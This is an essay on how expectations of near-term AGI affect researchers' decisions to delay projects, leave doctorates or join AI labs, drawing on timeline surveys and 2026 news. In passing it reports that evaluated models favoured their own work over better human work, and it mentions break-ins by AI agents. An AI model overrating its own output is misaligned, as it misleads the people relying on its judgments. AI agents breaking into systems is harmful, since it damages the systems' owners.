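Unlike a crew that delays its trip to Barnard's Star, someone who delays AI safety research has a deadline. It may come sooner as AI tools improve, because the same tools speed up the development of more dangerous AI. They may speed up that development before they speed up safety research, since capabilities research offers clearer feedback and depends more on engineering.

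*"Endgame safety" for AGI* gives several reasons why researchers won't be able to catch up at the last moment, even if they know much more by then. They will be under severe time pressure, because a less careful company may release its own AGI if they hesitate. They can't hire a hundred times as many people without taking on some who know little about the subject. Conceptual research may take years however many people do it, and persuading a field to accept an unfamiliar idea can take years more. They might also discover that the whole design is unsafe when nobody will agree to start again. If somebody had found the problem five years earlier, developers could easily have chosen a different design.

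AI could remove some of these limits. An AI system that does research a hundred times faster than a person might finish years of conceptual work in weeks, and a company could run more copies of it without lowering its standards. The system would do less to shorten a political negotiation or persuade a sceptical engineer. People would also have to trust its research on how far AI can be trusted.

*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an optimistic estimate from Ryan Greenblatt. Safety researchers might have one year with AI that triples their speed and another with AI that makes them ten times as fast. If they lost half the benefit to slow adoption and other difficulties, they would still gain the equivalent of about six extra years. Because the gain depends so much on how quickly researchers adopt the tools, the post recommends building the systems for automated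 safety research early. A safety researcher who accepts the case for waiting would put off her engineering-heavy experiments and spend the time preparing to hand them over to AI.

### What AI can do with a research project now

Whether to decline a project depends on how much of it AI can already do, and in mathematics that has changed very quickly. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions and carries a million-dollar prize. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the dispute over credit that followed. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Many researchers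 had spent years proving results that depended on it. A long project can therefore lose much of its value when AI refutes an assumption behind it, even if AI never attempts the project.

Experts disagree about whether AI has good ideas. Sahai (2026) writes in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* that the systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas" and do far more than calculate. Tilloy thinks the best public models carry out clear instructions superbly but still lack taste, and are worse than the best researchers at finding good questions or getting out of a dead end. The two may be describing different kinds of idea, since a system can find an unexpected way to prove a theorem without being able to identify which theorems are worth proving.

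AI has done less well at ordinary office research. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by its standards for staff. In October, the best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans.

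These weaknesses may not last long. In an earlier test, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job. AI failed every task, but Hong and colleagues report that he expected this to change by the end of the decade. Someone planning a three-year project can't assume that AI will still be poor at choosing questions in the project's final year. It is easier to guess the order in which AI will take over parts of the project. It will probably take over the parts with a clear goal and a checkable answer before it takes over deciding what the project is for.

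In an August 2026 interview, Jerry Tworek, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, guessed roughly that humans would remain important to AI research for at least two more years. 许 published a Chinese transcript, *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, whose headline is more definite, giving human researchers two years. Tworek agreed with Tilloy that current agents follow precise instructions very well but have poor ideas, and said that no model yet understands AI as deeply as someone who has worked on it for ten years. He now runs Core Automation, a company trying to build a highly automated AI lab. Its prospects depend on automating research, so he has an interest in thinking that this will happen soon.

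He also said that AI researchers keep telling one another that these are the last days of their work, so they should do as much as they can now and rest afterwards. The wait calculation implies the opposite, although both start from the belief that AI will soon do research much faster. Working as hard as possible makes sense for a researcher whose results will be useful before automation, or who is earning money that she won't be able to earn later. If nobody will use her results until after automation, she has little reason to exhaust herself producing them. Tworek described the work as extremely tiring, and a tired researcher may choose her projects badly.

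Narayanan (2026) offered a calmer view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July. He took seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but argued that no milestone inside a company's lab will suddenly put all researchers out of work. He expects research jobs to change radically and people to adapt. If he is right, researchers should expect to revise a long project several times, which is a reason to design it so that it can be revised.

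Some people would continue their work even if AI could do it better. Tilloy describes a talk by the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, who believes that his main value to society lies in showing how far sustained effort can take a human mind. He plans to study AI's proofs and pass them on while continuing his own research without AI. Tilloy considers this view self-serving, because he thinks research exists to produce results. But someone who holds it has no reason to put off a project because AI might soon do it faster.

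### When other people hear about the project

The wait calculation also leaves out competitors, who have access to the same tools. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, tried and failed to solve the problem about unclonable encryption a couple of years before AI made it tractable. When he heard the problem again at a talk in 2026, he gave it to the OpenAI model and checked its progress every two hours. About two weeks later he had a proof. Amit Sahai had heard the same question that month and worked on it with Prabhanjan Ananth, using the same model in a different way. Scientific American reports that they submitted their paper three hours and 18 minutes before Ragavan submitted his.

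Waiting had saved Ragavan a lot of work, but it also meant that his result would have appeared that day even if he had not worked on it. Ananth said that when someone mentions an open problem, people's first thought is now to see whether AI can solve it. A researcher who leaves a well-known problem until the tools improve will probably find many other people starting on it the same day. If she starts early, she may get the result before anyone else could.

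But an early start protects her only if nobody hears about it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned on the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a huge AI effort that solves it before the original project has reached its potential. He wrote that promising problems have become the scarce resource and that mathematicians may have an incentive to stop sharing their ideas, which he thought would reverse centuries of open science and do serious long-term damage to the field. Researchers also can't switch to problems that are safely beyond AI, because nobody knows which problems those are. AI's abilities change quickly, and AI companies don't publish their failures.

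The danger is greatest for students, who have few finished results and may need years to develop an idea. Buckmaster (2026) argues in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* that senior mathematicians are responsible for protecting young researchers' ideas and recognising their contributions. He and Levent Alpöge had released a related result the night before OpenAI's announcement.

A student can partly protect herself by choosing a project that needs more than a good question. A rival with a powerful model can start work on a conjecture within hours of hearing about it, but can't reproduce five years of field measurements or the trust of a hospital that shares its records. If her project is a single question, she might tell only her supervisor and a few colleagues until she has a partial result. She will then get less criticism, and may miss a comment in the first month that would have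 saved her two years of work.

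## How common these choices are

Nobody knows how many researchers have skipped a doctorate, changed jobs or put off a long project because they expect AGI soon. No published survey appears to cover whether AI researchers' or doctoral students' expectations about AGI changed their careers. Many surveys measure when researchers expect AGI to arrive, and other statistics record where they study and work, but neither shows whether those expectations influenced their career decisions.

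The closest thing to a direct count is the Harvard graduate's estimate of about 10 students over three years, which covers only Boston. Surveys of beliefs cover thousands of people and can suggest how many might have acted on a short timeline, but not whether anyone did. Figures on jobs and degrees record what people did but don't separate their motives. Press profiles and forum posts help explain how some people reasoned, but are almost useless for estimating how many others did the same.

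### How many researchers expect AGI soon

Few people would rearrange a career around AGI in 2030 unless they thought it had a serious chance of arriving by then, so the number who believe this roughly limits the number who make these choices. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) describes the best-known survey of these beliefs. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They paid respondents, sent many reminders and kept the invitation vague, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be the only ones to reply. About 15% replied, or 2,778 people.

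Taken together, the respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, a smaller group had given a 50% chance by 2060. But when Grace's team asked when every occupation could be fully automated, the 50% date was 2116. Machines that do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats sensitivity to wording as a general weakness of expert surveys. It also warns that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to reply.

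The results are now three years old. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described the new results as "coming soon".

The closest recent equivalent is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey from April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

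Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that chance included, AGI becomes more likely than not by about 2057, and the chance of it arriving by 2039 falls to about 20%. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, so the difference between its date of 2050 and the earlier survey's 2047 doesn't mean that AI researchers have become more cautious.

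People who volunteer to forecast AI give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its previous public survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

| Who answered | Event | Date of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| AI authors, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
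| AI authors, 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Futures Project's volunteers | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The typical published researcher probably does not expect AGI around 2030, though a student who reads mostly the AI Futures Project could easily believe that the whole field does.

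The experts may be underestimating how fast AI is progressing. In the spring survey, they expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The April 2026 review describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%. OpenAI announced its solution to one in September 2026. But researchers who believe AGI is far off won't plan around early AGI, even if they are wrong, so a count of timeline-driven choices should rely on what people believed when they chose.

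Experts also change their minds slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people to rate, on a ten-point scale, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The experts' average rose only 0.2 points in nine months. Some have probably changed their views further since, because the second survey came before the break-ins by AI agents, the proofs and the resignations of the summer and autumn.

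### What smaller surveys add

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to asking whether AGI matters to researchers now. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to be better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Among respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Academics were about neutral on average, while safety researchers disagreed strongly.

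About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, so this result is weak evidence about the whole group. About 47 people agreed with the statement. The share among all 1,090 would be 4% if every non-respondent disagreed and 94% if they all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but the sample can't rule them out. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme, with which Field was affiliated.

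Rejecting the statement doesn't imply short timelines either, since someone who expects AGI in 2045 may think it well worth worrying about. Field's question about existing machine learning methods is more useful, and only 27% agreed that these methods can produce AGI. Most people who expect AGI within five years think something close to current methods will produce it, because a wholly new approach would have little time to mature. So roughly a quarter of the researchers in this sample seem to have held a view that could support a firm bet on early AGI.

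Grace's survey gives a lower figure, with 10.3% of respondents saying they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Someone who gives up a doctorate because of AGI has presumably thought about it a great deal, though a student who worries only that AI will take her job might not call this thinking about social impacts.

University College London's survey was larger but is even less helpful on this point. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a team there surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. According to Tech Brew (2025), 51% thought that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, but the question mentioned no date, so the answers don't show how many expected AGI soon enough to affect their career decisions. Grace, who runs the competing survey, puts the UCL survey's response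 rate at 4%.

Even basic familiarity with AGI may be less common than people in the field assume. In *My hobby*, a blogger from the San Francisco Bay Area describes asking random attendees at NeurIPS in 2024 what AGI stands for. Of 38 people, 24 knew (63%). Researchers who didn't know were probably not choosing jobs based on AGI forecasts, though some attendees may have known the idea but not the English abbreviation. The sample is small, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about 47% to 77%, and awareness has surely grown since 2024.

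It is also hard to say which way non-response biases these surveys. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face who ignored her invitation to Grace's survey, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that such surveys probably attract more junior people, who get less email and have a stronger wish to be heard. If she is right, that is a drawback for forecasting but partly an advantage here, since junior people are the ones deciding whether to do a doctorate. Grace found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply and expected human-level machines earlier, so the overall forecast was somewhat too late.

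This evidence suggests that roughly a tenth to a quarter of AI researchers in 2023 to 2025 held beliefs that could have led them to bet their careers on early AGI. The upper figure could be too low, because people can also act on a small chance. A researcher whose median estimate for AGI is 2050 might still take a shorter degree as insurance against a 10% chance of AGI by 2030. The share has probably risen since then.

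Most people who expect near-term AGI don't visibly act on that belief. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement on the speed of AI development, warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. All 1,386 signatories were working at frontier AI companies when they signed. Some may have joined or stayed because of AGI, and for many it may have made no difference.

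### What researchers have done

According to Stanford University's AI Index, the share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took industry jobs rose from about 41% in 2011 to about 71% in 2022. Over the same period, the share entering academia fell from about 42% to 20%.

Short timelines can't explain much of that change. In 2022, the typical published AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task around 2060, the same date used in the counterfactual test. About 70% of that year's graduates went to industry, so this is roughly the share to expect when most of the field thinks AGI is decades away. A few of those graduates certainly had short timelines, and new graduates may not think like the average author. Still, any estimate of how much AGI expectations contribute to today's flow into industry should start from a baseline of about 70%.

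Departures before graduation would be more informative, but completion rates take years to reflect them. A student who began an American doctorate in September 2023, as AGI forecasts were shortening, would normally finish in 2028 or 2029. Until then, most statistics can't show whether a student has left for good or is taking a long time. Universities also tend not to record whether AGI was a reason for a withdrawal or leave of absence.

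Graduate school applications respond faster but are hard to interpret. They also increase when a weak job market sends more people to graduate school, and anxious applicants may each apply to more programmes. Short timelines can discourage some students from starting and persuade others, who could achieve little by 2028 anyway, to train for later. If expectations of AGI led 500 people not to apply and 500 others to apply, the total number of applicants wouldn't change, even though those expectations had determined 1,000 people's decisions.

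Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that the labs are drawing professors and students away from universities, and that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. A count of these moves would help gauge that loss, but it wouldn't show whether professors left because they thought they had little time to make a difference before AGI or because they wanted more computing power. The count would also depend on how the many academics who divide their time between a university and a company were classified.

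Fellowships in AI safety may offer better evidence because their applicants at least know about AGI, but the number of fellows depends on how many places there are. MATS has trained 446 people in four years, about 110 a year, and that number could grow simply because a donor gave more money or more researchers agreed to be mentors. The number of applicants would be a better measure of interest, but a paid research post with a well-known mentor is attractive whatever someone thinks about AGI, and one person can apply to every programme.

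The size of the AI safety field sets an upper limit on how many of its workers moved there because of short timelines. Todd estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 people work full-time on the risk of losing control of AI, and 100,000 to a million on making AI more capable. Even if all the safety workers had moved because of short timelines, they would equal 0.1% to 2% of the larger group. Many of them would have failed the 2060 test, since people were already working on AI safety when most expected AGI to take decades. Timeline-driven moves into the field are therefore rare compared with AI employment as a whole, however common they are among the people who write about it. There is no similar limit for choices that leave someone in the same occupation, such as dropping a slow project or taking a lab job two years early.

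### Pay, chips, funding and visas

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked 254 recent AI PhD graduates of leading American universities what they wanted from a job. It published the results in 2020, before the current forecasts of near-term AGI. Between 64% and 70% called each of these extremely important: opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenges, and ownership of their research. Three-quarters would consider an academic job, 68% a job at a large company, and 31% one in government.

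Any of those wishes could lead a researcher to join a frontier lab. The labs offer hard technical problems and, at least for a while, many opportunities for promotion. Graduates also rated government jobs as less attractive on all four counts, which might explain why few researchers move into policy, whether or not they think time is running out.

The survey shows that AI researchers had strong reasons to join companies even when AGI in five years was a fringe view. Nothing suggests that those reasons have disappeared, though the survey can't show how graduates rank them in 2026.

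Pay has become a much stronger reason to leave a PhD. A doctoral student at a leading American university typically lives on a stipend of around $40,000 to $50,000 a year. The Chicago student who left for ByteDance had a "high six-figure" offer, which is more than ten times as much. For that much money, even a student who expected AGI in 2060 might reasonably postpone or abandon her thesis.

The gap in computing power has grown too. In the talk that 虎嗅网 transcribed, Sohl-Dickstein said that the computation used to train the largest models had grown about 10-million-fold in a decade, or roughly fivefold every year. A university that doubled its computing power every year would have fallen behind by a factor of nearly 10,000 over that decade. In 2024, Princeton announced a cluster of 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for AI research, while Meta planned to own 350,000 by the end of the year. A researcher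 who wants to study the largest models has to work where they are trained, even if she thinks they will never lead to AGI.

Public funding can change how many people start a doctorate, even if nobody's beliefs about AGI change. The US National Science Foundation awarded about 2,000 graduate research fellowships in 2024 and about 1,500 in 2025. The fellowships cover all the sciences, so only some of the lost ones would have gone to AI students. But if a department admits fewer people because it has less money, enrolment falls just as it would if applicants had decided that AGI made the degree pointless.

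Immigration rules affect a large part of the field. CSET found that pay and immigration mattered more often to international graduates, while American citizens more often mentioned location, family and doing good for society. In September 2025, the American government imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers outside the country. The H-1B visa is the main route into skilled jobs. A large lab can afford the fee for a researcher it badly wants, but a university or a small safety nonprofit often can't. The fee could increase large labs' share of foreign researchers and reduce the total number who come.

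Competition between countries also affects where researchers end up. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* finds that America and China are pulling further ahead of other countries in training and recruiting the best AI researchers, while Europe is losing ground. A European student who moves to California may be going for money, colleagues and access to chips, and a forecast of AGI in 2029 may strengthen these reasons slightly or not at all.

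All of these causes strengthened during the years when timelines shortened. Moves to industry would correlate with shorter AGI timelines, but they would also correlate with rising salaries and chip purchases. It would be more informative to compare people who had the same offer, funding and visa but different forecasts, though no public dataset contains all four.

### What student polls measure

Polls of students produce larger numbers. In the 2026 Lumina–Gallup poll, 16% said they had changed their major because of AI's possible effects, but this doesn't show that they were planning for AGI.

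But the poll covered students in all subjects, who were mostly thinking of AI's effects on jobs. A student who switches from translation to nursing because chatbots translate well may never have heard of AGI, and she would make the same switch if AGI were due in 2060. Some students may also have moved into computing because they think AI will create work there. And changing major usually sets a student back a few courses, while giving up a doctorate can set them back several years, so people will change major on much weaker evidence.

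Computer science students are closer to AI researchers, but the evidence about them is limited. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 28 students. They averaged 4.54 on a seven-point scale for being stressed or anxious about their career prospects because of AI. The paper notes that 23 of them chose 4 or higher, but 4 is the midpoint, and only 11 chose a higher number.

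The students' anxiety had changed their plans less than one might expect. They averaged 3.21 when asked whether they had considered leaving their field, or had already left one, because of AI, and 2.61 when asked whether they had decided against particular courses. A sample of 28 students can't represent a whole discipline, and it probably missed those who had already left. Still, the results suggest that researchers shouldn't infer that people have changed careers because they say they are worried, even about their own jobs.

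### Why the stories mislead

Almost everything known about how people apply AGI forecasts to their careers comes from those who wrote about it or spoke to a journalist, and they are unusual in having done something worth describing. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME feature published a week after Coxon left Anthropic, centred on his resignation. Reporters would have had no reason to write about an employee who shared his fears and considered resigning that week but stayed.

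This kind of selection can make a rare choice look common. Suppose 1,000 researchers expect AGI within five years and 20 of them quit because of it. If journalists profile half of those who quit and one in 200 of the 980 who stay, readers will see 10 profiles of people who quit and about 5 of people who stayed. About two-thirds of the profiles will be of people who quit, although only 2% of the researchers did.

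Forums select people differently, because a student who is torn about dropping out has a reason to ask for advice and one who decided quickly doesn't. Sites such as LessWrong also attract readers who already think about AGI, so a post there about short timelines finds a sympathetic audience. Several of the best-documented cases come from that small community, and the people involved probably reason more explicitly and numerically than most.

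Selection can also hide cases. Someone who never applied for a doctorate because she expected AGI soon doesn't appear in any university's records and has no resignation to announce. Former employees may keep quiet because they still own shares or want another job in the industry. Declining a five-year project leaves no trace, so it could be the least reported of these choices even if it is the most common.

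The popularity of career advice is no better as a measure of behaviour. 虎嗅网 reports that Sohl-Dickstein's June talk spread widely on X in October 2026, but the line that attracted the most attention was about writing being a form of thinking. People may have shared the talk without accepting its forecast, let alone reconsidering their careers because of it.

### A study that could answer the question

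A reliable estimate would require surveying people before they decide. Researchers could ask several universities to invite everyone they admit to a machine learning doctorate, including those who later decline, and ask labs and fellowships to invite everyone they offer a place. They should pay people to reply and describe the survey in neutral terms, as Grace did, so that it doesn't appeal mainly to those who care about AGI.

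Each participant would estimate the probability that AGI, under one fixed definition, arrives by 2028, by 2032 and by 2042. They would list the options actually open to them, with the pay, computing power, funding and visa that come with each. They would then say which option they expected to take, and which they would take if they learned that AGI could not arrive before 2060 but every offer stayed the same. The study would follow them for at least five years and use enrolment and employment records where possible, because people who leave quickly are the hardest to survey.

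The 2060 question still relies on people understanding their own decisions. A choice experiment could check their answers by asking participants to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs and degrees, with the salary, number of chips, visa and date of AGI varied at random. Because the date would vary independently of the other features, the researcher could compare how much salary people would give up for, say, a shorter degree when AGI was two years away and when it was thirty years away. However, participants would not have to live with their choices, and some would find it hard to take an assigned date seriously.

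She could also try to change participants' real beliefs by showing half of them the Forecasting Research Institute's results, with a median of 2050, and the other half the November update in which Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Both forecasts are genuine, so she wouldn't be lying to anyone, but she would have to explain that they concern different milestones and show each group the other forecast afterwards. If the two groups later made different choices, the forecasts would be the likely cause.

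This study would be hard to run because it would need so many people. Suppose 20% of participants would leave academia anyway, and the shorter forecast raised this to 25%. The study would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But most people won't change their minds about AGI after reading a few pages. If only one in five did, and the effect on those people was the same five points, the difference would shrink to one point. Detecting that would take about 26,000 people in each group, or 52,000 in total, which is more than twice as many as Grace's team invited in 2023.

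News sometimes changes beliefs without a researcher having to intervene, which creates a natural experiment. The update by Lifland and colleagues appeared on 10 November 2026, about a month before many American doctoral programmes stop taking applications. A researcher could compare applicants who follow AI forecasts closely with those who don't, before and after that date, to see whether the first group withdrew more often. She would have to assume that nothing else that month affected the two groups differently, which is doubtful because people who follow AI forecasts also follow news about AI companies and jobs.

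Another limit of experiments and comparisons like these is that they measure only the net effect, so they would miss cases where the same forecast leads one student to leave a doctorate and another to start one. Researchers can count both only by asking people about their individual plans.

Adding the 2060 question to an existing survey would be a much cheaper start. With as many respondents as Grace had in 2023, a true share of 5% would be measured as about 4% to 6%, as long as those who replied resembled those who didn't. Faulty memory and flattering explanations would distort some answers, but the results would still show whether the share of researchers who have changed plans because of AGI is closer to one in 50 or one in five, which nobody can tell now.
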